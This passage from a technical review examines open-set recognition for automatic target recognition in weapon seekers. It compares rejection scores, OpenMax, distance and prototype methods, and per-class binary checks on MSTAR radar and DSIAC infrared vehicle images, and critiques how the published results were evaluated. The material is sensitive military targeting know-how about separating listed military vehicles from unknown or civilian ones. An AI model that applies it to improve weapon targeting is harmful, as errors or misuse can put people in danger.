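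Using one score both to reject unknown objects and to flag likely errors on known ones is also a compromise. *VOLTA* (2026) describes earlier work in which many methods that beat softmax at detecting unknown objects were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on known objects. Engineers could avoid some of this compromise by keeping two scores, such as energy to decide whether to accept an object and softmax to show how uncertain its classification is.

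### Whether any score wins consistently

In comparisons from 2025 and 2026, no rejection method was consistently best. Krumpl and colleagues found that none of the 21 methods they compared was best for every kind of training, even though all the networks had the same design. The rankings vary even more when the network design or the type of unknown object changes.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* (2026) contains a clear reversal among the three simplest scores. The networks learned to recognise bird species in successive batches, called tasks, instead of all at once. The table gives the AUROC for networks with an ordinary last layer.

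| Number of tasks | Maximum softmax | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.793 | 0.842 | 0.838 |
| 10 | 0.774 | 0.809 | 0.799 |
| 20 | 0.796 | 0.781 | 0.734 |

On the same collection of photographs, maximum logit and energy beat softmax by more than four points with five tasks, but with 20 tasks softmax came first and energy scored six points below it. This is possibly because learning in many small batches leaves the logits of early and late classes on different scales, which would make their absolute size a poor guide to familiarity.

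Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier looked for a pattern behind such reversals. They compared many scores on four collections of small photographs and grouped the unknown images by how much they differed from the known ones. On convolutional networks, the type most common in radar work, scores based on the margin between classes did best when the unknown objects were similar to the known ones. Scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the difference grew. On vision transformers, a newer design, a third family of scores did best. Simple probability scores were the best way to spot the network's mistakes on both designs.

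*CORE* found that logit scores were the most consistent category across network designs, while feature-based scores were more likely to break down when the design changed. This consistency is a practical advantage, but it doesn't guarantee strong performance. *BootOOD* (2025) notes that in large evaluations, post-hoc methods of all kinds often stop improving when the unknown objects resemble known classes, as when an unlisted tank looks like a listed one.

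The rankings may also not carry over to radar. Nearly all come from collections with very varied images, and *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that standard scores perform worse when the training data come from a single domain, such as remote sensing. MSTAR is a narrow domain because its images are similar grey crops of vehicles from one radar.

An engineer without examples of the unknown objects therefore has little basis for choosing a score. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier propose a partial solution, predicting a shortlist of suitable scores from eight measurements of how tightly and evenly a trained network's features cluster by class. They fitted the predictor on one convolutional design and tested it on another. The best score on the shortlist came 55–80% closer to the best available result than the strongest single score used everywhere. This comparison favours the shortlist,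 because an engineer would need examples of unknown objects to pick its best score.

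## Rejecting by distance from the known classes

Softmax, logit and energy scores use only the network's outputs for the object in view. Distance methods also store where the training examples lie in the space of features or logits, and they reject an object that is too far from all of them. The network then works more like a signature seeker, but with learned features instead of heat or height. The designer has to choose the reference points, the distance measure and the rejection threshold.

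### Support vector machines

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two groups of training examples with the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap on either side. If one group is tanks, everything on that side of the boundary counts as a tank, including objects that resemble no tank in the training data.

*An evaluation of open set recognition for FLIR images* (Scherreik and Rigling, 2015) tested two remedies on forward-looking infrared images. The 1-vs-set machine adds a second boundary parallel to the first and rejects objects beyond it. The slab between the two boundaries has no ends, so an object inside it can still be far from every training example. The probabilistic open-set SVM (POS-SVM) estimates a probability for each class and uses rejection thresholds chosen by experiment.

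For the open-set test, Scherreik and Rigling sorted vehicles into three broad classes (wheeled vehicles, armoured personnel carriers and tanks) and withheld one or more of these classes from training. The classes probably differ more from one another than two models of tank do, so the test is a weak guide to how these methods handle unknown vehicles that closely resemble known ones.

In 2016, Scherreik and Rigling turned to radar. Xiao and colleagues list two methods from that work on the MSTAR data, POS-SVM and the Weibull-calibrated SVM (W-SVM). The W-SVM uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate how high a river may rise in a century. The theory suits rejection because the limit on how unusual a tank may look before it is rejected depends mainly on the most unusual tanks in the training data. Under broad conditions, the largest values in big samples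 follow one of three families of curves, whatever the shape of the rest of the data. The W-SVM uses one of these, the Weibull distribution, to lower the probability of a known class as an object's distance from the training examples increases.

### How OpenMax works

In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) applied the same theory to neural networks. Their method, OpenMax, replaces the softmax step of a trained network and adds "unknown" to the possible answers. Mahdavi and Carvalho call it the first deep open-set classifier that worked without background examples.

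Engineers prepare OpenMax in three steps:

1. They run the training images through the network and keep the logits of every image that it classifies correctly.
2. They average these logits within each class, which gives one mean vector *μₖ* for class *k*.
3. They measure how far each training image's logits lie from its class mean and fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances. Bendale and Boult used the 20 largest.

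The fitted curve turns any distance *d* beyond a starting point *τₖ* into an outlier probability:

*Wₖ*(*d*) = 1 − exp[−((*d* − *τₖ*)/*λₖ*)^*κₖ*]

The scale *λₖ* and shape *κₖ* also come from the fit. For example, if *τ* is 5, *λ* is 4 and *κ* is 2, a distance of 6 gives an outlier probability of 0.06, and a distance of 10 gives 0.79.

When a new object arrives, OpenMax takes the classes with the highest logits and calculates an outlier probability for each. It then removes part of each logit:

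revised score = *zₖ* × (1 − *rₖ* × *Wₖ*)

The rank weight *rₖ* is 1 for the top class and smaller for each class below it. (The weight formula printed in Bendale and Boult's paper is backwards, since it would leave the scores of distant objects almost unchanged. Later radar calculations use the version given here.) The score for "unknown" is the sum of the amounts removed, and softmax converts all *K* + 1 scores into probabilities. The system rejects the object if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

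The clear vehicle in the softmax example has logits of 9, 2 and 1. If OpenMax revises only the top class, and that class has an outlier probability of 0.8, it moves 9 × 0.8 = 7.2 to "unknown" and leaves 1.8. The four scores are then 1.8, 2, 1 and 7.2. Their exponentials are 6.0, 7.4, 2.7 and 1,339, so "unknown" gets a probability of 1,339 / 1,356, or 0.99. The table repeats the calculation for other outlier probabilities.

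| Outlier probability | Left with the top class | Moved to "unknown" | Final probability, top class | Final probability, "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| 0.4 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.6 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 7.2 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

The softmax step pushes the outlier probability toward 0 or 1. An increase from 0.4 to 0.6 before this step takes the system from fairly confident acceptance to fairly confident rejection, so the final 0.99 does not mean a 99% chance that the vehicle is unknown.

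Giusti, Ghio and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional Similarity-Based Openmax Classifier for Open Set Recognition in SAR Images*, give the full calculation for two real radar images. They trained their network on eight types of vehicle and excluded two others, the 2S1 gun and the BMP-2.

| | Known vehicle | Unknown vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Highest logit | 22.38 (BTR-70) | 20.95 (M2) |
| Distance from the mean of that class | 5.53 | 20.26 |
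| Outlier probability | 0 | 0.99 |
| Revised score of that class | 22.38 | 0.01 |
| Score for "unknown" | 14.24 | 39.94 |
| Answer | BTR-70 | Unknown |

Ordinary softmax would have given both vehicles a confidence of at least 0.99. Their highest logits are also close, so the distance from the class mean separates the two.

### What OpenMax misses

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 images: 50,000 from the 1,000 ImageNet classes, 15,000 from other classes and 15,000 "fooling" images generated by an algorithm to deceive a network. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax did with its best threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. Half of the images that OpenMax should have rejected were fooling images. It rejected these particularly well, but a weapon is unlikely to encounter many of them by accident.

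They also proved that OpenMax limits the region in which the network will name a known class. Inputs like those Hein and colleagues studied, whose logits grow without limit, move ever further from every class mean and so eventually leave this region. But the proof applies to distances between logits, and two different objects can have similar logits. Bendale and Boult found that OpenMax was unlikely to reject unknown classes that were only fine-grained variants of known ones. For example, it might fail to reject a T-62 when the library contains only the T-72.

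Objects with small logits cause another problem, because OpenMax has little score to move from the known classes to "unknown". With logits of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, even an outlier probability of 1 for the top class gives "unknown" a final probability of only 0.32. This is one reason for the extra threshold on the highest probability.

Giusti and colleagues trace further errors to how OpenMax sums the score for "unknown". Removing part of a negative logit lowers that score, so a network that produces large negative logits may accept objects that it should reject. A network with few negative logits may reject objects that it should accept. Suppose that the known vehicle with logits of 9, 5 and 1 has an outlier probability of 0.3 for the right class and 1 for the others, since it lies far from their means. If OpenMax revises only the top class, the right class scores 6.3 and "unknown" scores 2.7,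 so the system accepts the vehicle. If OpenMax revises all three classes with rank weights of 1, 2/3 and 1/3, the right class still scores 6.3 but "unknown" scores 6.37, so the system wrongly rejects the vehicle.

The number of classes to revise and the number of distances in the Weibull fit are therefore important settings. Fitting more distances made OpenMax reject more unknown images but also more known ones. Bendale and Boult suggest choosing the settings with a sample of open-set images, which a weapon designer may not have. Two radar variants are meant to work without such a sample. Giusti and colleagues shift the logits so that none is negative, and use all the distances instead of only the largest. Oveis, Giusti and colleagues (2023), in *Extended Openmax approach for the classification of radar images*, also aimed to need no prior knowledge of the unknown objects, and tested their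 version on MSTAR.

### Mahalanobis distance, neighbours and mixtures

OpenMax measures ordinary distance, or a mixture of distance and angle, from a single mean. Ordinary distance treats a difference of one unit as equally unusual in every direction, even if a class varies much more in some directions than in others. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

*dₖ* = √[(*f* − *μₖ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μₖ*)]

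Here *f* is the object's feature vector and *μₖ* is the average feature vector of class *k*. The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The system rejects the object if its distance to the nearest known class is too large.

Suppose a class has its mean at (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 2 in the first feature and 0.5 in the second, and the features are uncorrelated. An object at (3, 0) is 3 units from the mean but only 1.5 standard deviations away. An object at (0, 2) is much more unusual for this class because it is 4 standard deviations from the mean, even though the distance is only 2 units.

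The calculation needs the inverse of Σ, which doesn't exist if there are fewer training images than features. A network with 1,000 features would therefore need well over 1,000 images, or some approximation to Σ. Many radar experiments use only a few hundred images.

A single mean can also be misleading. If a vehicle's side views give values near −5 on some feature and its front views give values near 5, the class mean can be 0. An unknown object at 0 then has a Mahalanobis distance of zero and looks like a perfect example of the class, although no training image lies near it.

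Deep nearest-neighbour methods avoid this by measuring the distance from the new object to the closest stored training features. Some use the *k*-th closest instead, so that one odd training image matters less. The object at 0 is about 5 units from its nearest neighbour, so the system can reject it. However, the system has to store the training features and search them for every object.

A Gaussian mixture is a compromise between the two. It describes the training features as a sum of several bell-shaped clusters:

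*p*(*f*) = Σ *πⱼ* N(*f*; *μⱼ*, Σⱼ)

Each cluster *j* has its own mean, covariance and share *πⱼ* of the data, and the system rejects objects whose density *p*(*f*) is low. In the example, one cluster would be centered at −5 and another at 5, with almost no density between them.

Researchers have disagreed about how much performance is lost in practice by representing each class with a single mean. Bendale and Boult argued that if a network recognises an object from any angle, its logits should depend little on the view, although they expected several means per class to help in some cases. In *Exploring Reinforced Class Separability and Discriminative Representations*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2024) found that using more than one reference point per class on MSTAR could help, but that adding many brought no significant gain and sometimes made the results worse. They suspected overfitting on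 a small dataset.

Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours were both unreliable in Lee and Kim's radar test, where they did much worse after the known and unknown vehicles were swapped.

Radar researchers fitted Gaussian mixtures to the intermediate layers of recognition networks and tested them on an extended version of the SAMPLE data, with clutter and confuser vehicles that they hadn't used in training. They reported a gain of more than ten percentage points over a baseline. The gain is encouraging, but the false acceptance rate could still be high if the baseline was poor.

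### Training for distance

All the methods so far measure distances in a network that learned only to separate the known classes. Its features may be spread out in ways that leave little room for unknown objects. Prototype learning changes the training so that distance becomes more useful. Each class gets a prototype *pₖ*, a point in feature space that the network learns along with its weights. The probability of a class depends on how close the features are to its prototype:

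P(*k*) = e^(−γ*d*(*f*, *pₖ*)) / Σⱼ e^(−γ*d*(*f*, *pⱼ*))

where γ controls how sharply the probability falls with distance. Additional loss terms pull each training image towards its own prototype and push different prototypes apart, so that the known classes form tight clusters with space between them.

Gao and colleagues measured how the loss function affects recognition, using four known and six unknown MSTAR vehicles. They report F1, which combines precision (how often a label is right when the system uses it) with recall (what share of a class's members get the right label). Average F1 was 67.3% with ordinary cross-entropy, 74.5% with a loss that pulls images towards their class centres, and 81.5% with their full set of losses.

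Gao and colleagues' system finds the nearest prototype and accepts the object if the distance is within a limit for that class. The limit is the largest distance among the correctly classified training images of the class, so one odd training image can widen it. Lee and Kim set their limits in much the same way, but theirs were much too loose. The rule worked better for Gao and colleagues, perhaps because their clusters were tighter, but the two studies also used different vehicles and networks.

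Reciprocal-point learning replaces the prototype of each class *k* with a reciprocal point, which represents everything that does not belong to that class. Training pushes the images of class *k* away from this point. The minus sign before γ disappears, so the class whose reciprocal point is furthest away gets the highest probability. If γ is 1, distances of 9, 2 and 1 give the first class a probability of 0.999, as logits of 9, 2 and 1 did. The formula alone is therefore still closed-set, so the system also needs a minimum distance. It rejects an object that is closer than this to the reciprocal point of its most likely class.

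Xiao and colleagues add a loss term that discourages the network from pushing the features of known vehicles outward indefinitely. This keeps the feature space bounded, and unknown objects should remain nearer its center. They also initialize the network's first layer with filters based on a physical model of how edges and corners of different lengths and directions scatter radar waves.

Training still uses only known vehicles, so an unknown vehicle ends up in the middle, or between the clusters, only if the network has learned features that distinguish it from the known ones.

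### Results on radar images

Gao and colleagues trained on three MSTAR vehicles (the BMP-2, BTR-70 and T-72) and used the other seven as unknowns. The table gives some of the methods they compared.

| Method | Known vehicles kept | Unknown vehicles accepted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMax | 74.9% | 20.7% |
| Extreme value machine | 91.8% | 7.7% |
| Earlier prototype method | 86.7% | 14.6% |
| Fixed class centres | 81.1% | 3.7% |
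| Adversarial reciprocal points | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| Gao and colleagues' prototype method | 94.4% | 5.8% |

The new prototype method beats four of the others on both measures. Fixed class centres accept fewer unknown vehicles but also reject far more real targets, though a different threshold might have reversed that. The new method still accepts 5.8% of unknown vehicles, which is significant when they are common. The test had 1,838 images of unknown vehicles and 587 of known ones, so about one in six of the vehicles the method accepted was unknown.

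Reciprocal points came last in this test but first in the one by Xiao and colleagues, who trained on seven vehicles and withheld three. Their version, which includes the radar-based filters, was correct on 89.0% of test images, compared with 86.7% for thresholding the maximum logit and 73.7% for OpenMax. Some of the 2.3-percentage-point advantage over the logit threshold may come from the filters instead of the reciprocal points.

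Xiao and colleagues report no separate false acceptance rate, and it cannot be calculated from their overall accuracy of 89.0%. Of their 2,425 test images, 587 showed unknown vehicles. If accuracy is simply the share of correct answers, there were about 267 errors. The false acceptance rate would be 45% if all of these were unknown vehicles accepted as known, and zero if all were errors on known vehicles.

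The distances in both tests also partly reflect the ground around the vehicle. Shaya blanked out the central 96 × 96 pixels of every MSTAR image, leaving only a 16-pixel frame of terrain, and a network still classified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time. A method that compares such features by distance may therefore reject an unknown vehicle because of the ground it is parked on, and in use it might reject a known tank that has moved to a different field. Gao and colleagues tried to reduce this effect by cropping the images to 64 × 64 pixels and directing the network's attention towards the vehicle and its shadow.

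Researchers have also tried OpenMax on infrared images, in comparison with the yes-or-no checks that the next section describes.

### Range profiles under jamming

A high-resolution range profile (HRRP) is a one-dimensional radar record of echo strength along the line of sight. A radar can produce one faster than a full image, which makes HRRPs attractive for recognising aircraft. In *JointHRRP-Net*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that most open-set tests on range profiles use fairly clean signals. They added random noise and up to four types of jamming to simulated profiles of twelve aircraft. Their network first separates the echo from the jamming, then classifies the echo.

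For the open-set test, Zhao and colleagues treated nine aircraft as known and three as unknown, and applied OpenMax to the top three classes with a rejection threshold of 0.5. The system accepted 99.75% of the known aircraft and named 96.29% of them correctly, and the AUROC was 90.53%. These are strong figures for jammed signals, but they do not report what share of the unknown aircraft the system rejected at that threshold.

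If the two figures come from the same score, they set an upper limit on the share of unknown aircraft that the system rejected. Every accepted known aircraft scores higher than every rejected unknown one, so the AUROC must be at least 0.9975 times that share. The share therefore can't exceed 0.9053/0.9975, or about 91%, but it could be as low as zero.

If the scores of known and unknown aircraft both follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.9053 puts their averages about 1.86 standard deviations apart. At the threshold that accepts 99.75% of known aircraft, the system would then also accept 83% of unknown ones. Lowering the acceptance of known aircraft to 95% would cut that to about 42%. These estimates are rough because OpenMax scores are unlikely to follow neat bell curves, and the true figures may be quite different.

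The test also used a single fixed choice of unknown aircraft. Zhao and colleagues used their measured profiles, which covered only three aircraft, to test ordinary classification.

### Comparing results from different class splits

Ranking the methods by putting these results in one table would be a mistake, as the tests by Gao and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues show. Both used the same 2,425 test images and included OpenMax, but the three vehicles known in one test are the three unknown in the other.

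| | Three known, seven unknown | Seven known, three unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if a system rejects everything | 75.8% | 24.2% |
| OpenMax, accuracy | 78.2% | 73.7% |
| OpenMax, average F1 | 67.5% | 74.1% |
| Reciprocal points, accuracy | 71.9% | 89.0% |

OpenMax was more accurate with three known vehicles (78.2%) than with seven (73.7%), but its F1 was higher with seven. With three known vehicles, a system that rejected every object would have been 75.8% accurate, only 2.4 points below OpenMax and above the reciprocal-point method. With seven, a system that named every known vehicle correctly and never rejected anything would also have been 75.8% accurate, more than OpenMax achieved.

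Researchers often describe the difficulty of a split by its openness:

openness = 1 − √[2 × known classes / (known classes + all classes in the test)]

With ten classes in the test, openness is 9% when seven are known and 32% when three are known. It depends only on the number of classes, not on how similar they are.

Gao and colleagues' own results show how much this omission can matter. Their method reached an accuracy of 94.2% and an F1 of 90.7% with the BMP-2, BTR-70 and T-72 as known vehicles. With four randomly chosen known vehicles, it reached only 81.6% and 81.5%, even though the openness fell from 32% to 24%, which should make the task easier. The choice of vehicles lowered accuracy by more than twelve points, which is more than the gap between first and fifth place in some published comparisons.

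## Adding a yes-or-no check for each known class

A recogniser can also decide in two stages. A closed-set classifier proposes a class, and a second stage tests whether the object belongs to it. If the classifier proposes "T-72", the second stage only has to accept or reject that label, much as a signature seeker compares an object with one stored description. This is the learned design closest to a signature test, but the network learns its test from example images, whereas engineers set the limits of a signature gate.

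### The category-aware binary classifier

Safaei and colleagues add one binary classifier, or check, for each known class to ResNet-18, a standard image network. The closed-set classifier and all the checks use the same list of features *f*. The check for class *k* computes

*qₖ* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*uₖ*)), with *uₖ* = *vₖ* · *f* + *cₖ*,

where *vₖ* and *cₖ* are weights and a constant learned for that check. This function, the sigmoid, turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Each *qₖ* depends only on its own *uₖ*, so the values need not add up to one, and all of them can be low for the same object.

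In use, the system takes the class with the highest softmax probability and uses only the check for that class. It accepts that class if the check's value is at least 0.9 and otherwise labels the object "unknown". The table gives an example with invented numbers for a library of three vehicles.

| Object | Softmax: T-72, BMP-2, pickup | Checks: T-72, BMP-2, pickup | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-72 | 0.99, 0.01, 0.00 | 0.97, 0.20, 0.01 | T-72 |
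| Unknown vehicle | 0.99, 0.01, 0.00 | 0.55, 0.10, 0.05 | Unknown |
| Another unknown vehicle | 0.35, 0.60, 0.05 | 0.93, 0.70, 0.02 | Unknown |

The last vehicle would pass the check for the T-72, but the classifier proposed the BMP-2, so the system rejects it. If passing any check were enough, each class added to the library would give non-targets another chance to match, as extra templates do. Using only the proposed class's check reduces this risk, though probably not by much, because the classifier tends to propose the class whose check the object is most likely to pass.

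The obvious way to train a check is to treat every image of its own class as a positive example and every other image as a negative one. With five equally common vehicles, each check would see four negatives for every positive, which Safaei and colleagues warn would skew its boundary. They use hard negatives instead, meaning the wrong class that the image comes closest to matching. For an image of class *y*, the loss is

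*L* = −ln *q_y* − min ln(1 − *qᵢ*), taken over every class *i* other than *y*.

The first term falls as the value for the right class rises. The second term penalises only the wrong class with the highest value, because ln(1 − *qᵢ*) is lowest for that class. Suppose an image of a T-72 scores 0.80 on the T-72 check, 0.60 on the BMP-2 check and 0.10 or less on the other three. The loss is 0.223 + 0.916 = 1.139. Training on this image raises the T-72 value and lowers the BMP-2 value, so each image supplies one positive example and one negative one. The system learns the checks and the closed-set classifier together.

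Each check's negative examples are all other known vehicles, so it may still accept a bus that shares features with its class. The region it accepts also has no outer limit, unlike the box enclosed by a signature gate. A value of at least 0.9 only requires *uₖ* to be at least 2.2, which holds everywhere on one side of a flat boundary in feature space, although Safaei and colleagues describe the boundary as compact. An object far from every training image can therefore pass with a higher value than a real T-72.

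### Infrared results at three ranges

Safaei and colleagues tested the checks on the DSIAC images, with five known vehicles and three unknown ones. The table gives their infrared results, averaged over three random choices of known vehicles. The figures after ± are standard deviations, and the last column is the accuracy of choosing among the five known vehicles and "unknown".

| Method | AUROC, 1,000 m | AUROC, 2,000 m | AUROC, 3,000 m | AUROC, ranges combined | Accuracy, ranges combined |
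|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.943 ± 0.009 | 0.949 ± 0.037 | 0.861 ± 0.071 | 0.920 ± 0.012 | 78.1% |
| Maximum logit | 0.946 ± 0.010 | 0.935 ± 0.054 | 0.837 ± 0.102 | 0.888 ± 0.017 | 72.1% |
| OpenMax | 0.939 ± 0.006 | 0.934 ± 0.041 | 0.870 ± 0.062 | 0.908 ± 0.012 | 81.4% |
| Binary checks | 0.963 ± 0.011 | 0.962 ± 0.017 | 0.875 ± 0.086 | 0.929 ± 0.023 | 86.4% |

The checks had the highest average AUROC at every range, but only by a small margin. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that accepted 95% of known vehicles at 1,000 m would also accept about 19% of unknown ones with the checks and 28% with softmax. At 3,000 m, the figures would be 51% and 54%.

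The spreads overlap at every range, and at 3,000 m they are several times larger than the lead. The checks may still have a real advantage, because much of the variation probably comes from which vehicles were unknown. If every method was tested with the same unknown vehicles, the checks could have scored highest each time, but the published averages do not show whether they did. Safaei and colleagues also call their method more reliable because its standard deviations were the lowest overall. That is true when visible and infrared results are averaged together, but on infrared images alone the checks' scores varied slightly more than those of softmax or OpenMax.

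The gain in six-way accuracy was much larger, at 8.3 percentage points over softmax. Some of it may come from the thresholds. OpenMax separated known from unknown vehicles less well than softmax (AUROC 0.908 against 0.920), yet its accuracy was 3.3 points higher. A poor softmax threshold could cause this, and the paper gives a threshold only for the checks. The false acceptance rate also can't be determined from the accuracy. If the test had equal numbers of each vehicle, the system could have accepted anywhere from none to 36% of the unknown vehicles with the same 13.6% error rate.

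In a further experiment on the combined ranges, the second stage did not seem to be enough by itself. When Safaei and colleagues trained the checks with an ordinary binary loss, the infrared AUROC was 0.916, slightly below plain softmax. The hard-negative loss raised it to 0.929 on infrared images and from 0.907 to 0.949 on visible images. Hard negatives may matter more for visible images, or the infrared test may be too small to show their effect.

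Warner and Patel (2024), in *Characterizing open-set ATR methods to detect out of distribution data*, used the same design to tell ships from clutter in satellite images. They report that it identified unknown images better than OpenMax did, but their abstract gives no figures, and the images were not infrared.

### SCOUR

The binary checks share their features with the classifier, so if those features cannot distinguish a bus from a tank, both stages may fail. Cuellar, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Simultaneous Classification of Objects with Unknown Rejection (SCOUR) Using Infra-Red Sensor Imagery*, use a separate second-stage network that engineers can add to an existing classifier without retraining it. Both networks still learn from the same images of known vehicles, so they may fail on some of the same inputs.

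Brignac and Mahalanobis, two members of the group, had earlier tried the stages in the opposite order. In their *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition* (2024), one network checks whether an object is known, and another classifies it only if it is. Unlike SCOUR, this design needs sample unknown objects for training.

SCOUR's second network, the detector, has one output per class. Training uses regression, fitting the outputs to targets of 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The loss is the average squared difference between outputs and targets, so an output of 1.3 for the right class adds as much loss as one of 0.7. Training therefore doesn't push the outputs up indefinitely, whereas training with cross-entropy keeps pushing the logits further apart.

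Some vehicles are harder to recognise than others, so the same output can mean different things for different classes. SCOUR corrects for this with the average *μₖ* and standard deviation *σₖ* of the detector's outputs for class *k*, measured on validation images of that class:

normalised score = (*sₖ* − *μₖ*) / *σₖ*

Suppose the detector's outputs for real T-72s average 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and those for real pickups average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.20. An output of 0.75 then gives a normalised score of −3 for the T-72, which is very low for that class, and +0.25 for the pickup, which is typical for a pickup. The system multiplies each class's normalised score by that class's softmax probability, picks the class with the largest product and rejects the object if that product is below a threshold.

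The product resembles the probability that an object is both a T-72 and in the library, but normalised scores can be negative or greater than one, so the product can only rank objects. Negative scores can also make the published formula choose the wrong class. Suppose the classifier gives the object above a 98% chance of being a T-72 and a 2% chance of being a pickup, and the detector's output for "pickup" is only 0.04, a normalised score of −3.3. The products are −2.94 for the T-72 and −0.07 for the pickup. The pickup's product is larger, so the system would call the object a pickup, even though both networks gave that class a low score. A threshold above zero would prevent this, but it would also reject every real target whose normalised score is below its class average. Taking the name from the classifier and using only that class's product would avoid this error. The paper does not mention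 the problem, so its software may already work this way.

### Tracked and wheeled vehicles

Cuellar and colleagues divided 11 classes from the DSIAC infrared data into known and unknown groups in three ways. In the mixed split, seven military classes were known, and the unknowns were the T-72, the ZSU-23-4, a pickup and a sport utility vehicle (SUV). They then made the five tracked vehicles known and the six wheeled ones unknown, before swapping the two groups.

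SCOUR was compared with three methods from general image recognition. Good Classifier, from Vaze and colleagues, is a carefully trained closed-set network with a threshold on its score. CAC trains a network to cluster images around fixed class centres, and ARPL+CS combines reciprocal points with artificial images made to confuse the network. Each table cell gives the AUROC, followed by the accuracy on known vehicles.

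| Method | Mixed split | Tracked known, wheeled unknown | Wheeled known, tracked unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUR | 0.90, 82.9% | 0.79, 78.7% | 0.87, 69.9% |
| Good Classifier | 0.80, 79.9% | 0.53, 78.3% | 0.80, 75.9% |
| CAC | 0.76, 81.8% | 0.67, 76.1% | 0.53, 79.6% |
| ARPL+CS | 0.56, 57.6% | 0.61, 27.8% | 0.45, 55.1% |

SCOUR rejected unknown vehicles best in all three splits, and its AUROC varied the least. When the known and unknown groups were swapped, Good Classifier's AUROC rose from near chance to 0.80, while CAC's fell. Lee and Kim also found in their radar test that results depended on which classes were treated as known.

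ARPL+CS is a weak baseline here. Its accuracy on the five tracked vehicles was 27.8%, when guessing would give about 20%, so its training had probably gone wrong. Cuellar and colleagues also report only a single run per method and split, so the smaller gaps may be partly due to chance.

The tracked-known split is the closest to a weapon's task because its known classes are tracked military vehicles and its unknowns include the pickup and the SUV. SCOUR's AUROC was lowest on this split, at 0.79. Under the bell-curve assumption, a threshold that keeps 95% of known vehicles would accept about 69% of unknown ones at that AUROC, compared with 44% at the mixed split's 0.90. Cuellar and colleagues do not report how often SCOUR accepted the two civilian vehicles.

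When the wheeled vehicles were the known classes, SCOUR was better at rejecting unknowns but less accurate on known vehicles. It misnamed about 30% of the known vehicles, compared with 20% for CAC and 24% for Good Classifier. The known classes included the pickup and the SUV as well as armoured vehicles such as the BRDM-2, so some of the errors may have been civilian vehicles labelled as military, which the AUROC would not measure.

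Attaching the detector to a better classifier could improve accuracy, but in the same study a more accurate network was worse at rejecting unknowns. When Cuellar and colleagues replaced their small network with ResNet-18, accuracy on the mixed split rose from 82.9% to 83.8%, but AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.82. On CIFAR-10, with animals known and vehicles unknown, accuracy rose from 88.2% to 92.5% and AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.83.

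These results conflict with the correlation between accuracy and rejection that Vaze and colleagues reported, but they are weak evidence against it as a general rule. ResNet-18 replaced both the classifier and the detector, so the drop may come from the detector. The new networks also trained for 40 passes through the infrared data, while the old ones trained for up to 120.

### What range and image size leave to recognise

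Cuellar and colleagues report that the infrared camera has a 300-millimetre lens and detector elements 28 micrometres apart. One pixel therefore covers about 9 centimetres at 1,000 m and 28 centimetres at 3,000 m, so the camera records little detail at long range.

| Range | Side view of a vehicle 7 m long and 2.3 m high | Wheel 1 m across |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 75 × 25 pixels | 11 pixels |
| 3,000 m | 25 × 8 pixels | 4 pixels |
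| 5,000 m | 15 × 5 pixels | 2 pixels |

Every method Safaei and colleagues tested did worse at 3,000 m than at shorter ranges, perhaps because wheels and tracks are hard to tell apart at that distance. They enlarged each vehicle to fit a 224 × 224 pixel image, but this adds no detail. They report no results beyond 3,000 m, although the data extend to 5,000 m.

Cuellar and colleagues resized every image to 32 × 32 pixels. A side view 32 pixels long has about as much detail as the camera records at 2,300 m, so resizing discards detail from images taken at closer range. The comparison between SCOUR and the other methods is fair at that size, but their ranking could change with larger images, particularly for ResNet-18, whose first layers they had to modify for such small images. They also give no results by range, so the 0.90 could be an average of good rejection at short range and poor rejection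 at long range.

Resizing also hides how big the vehicle really is. A seeker that knows the range can use height as a gate, but a network that receives every vehicle at about the same size cannot. Engineers could add a size gate before the network, although at 3,000 m a difference of half a metre in height is only about two pixels.

Safaei and colleagues appear to have trained and tested at the same ranges. In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary detector on the same infrared data, using four vehicles at 1,000 to 2,500 m. Its mean average precision, which combines finding vehicles with naming them, was 99.6% at those ranges but 37.7% at 3,000 m, and only 16.3% for the pickup. The test included no unknown vehicles, but a yes-or-no check trained at short range might similarly reject real targets that look too small and blurred.

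### Results from a single set of recordings

All these infrared results for neural networks come from the DSIAC data. Safdar and colleagues describe a desert test in which each vehicle drove in circles while a camera filmed it for a minute at 30 frames a second, once by day and once by night at each of nine ranges, for a total of 18 videos per vehicle. Each class is therefore probably a single vehicle with a warm engine. The tests do not show whether a check would accept another T-72, or the same one after it had been parked overnight.

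*Multiple View Generation and Classification of Mid-wave Infrared Images using Deep Learning* (2020) reports that each video shows two full circles, so over 1,800 frames the heading changes by only about 0.4° per frame. If researchers divide the frames at random, nearly every test image of a known vehicle will have a near copy in the training set, while the unknown vehicles will have none. A network could then get a good AUROC partly by recognising the copies. Neither Safaei and colleagues nor Cuellar and colleagues explain how they divided the frames. A stricter test would use one night's videos for training and another's for testing, but the data may not include a second night.

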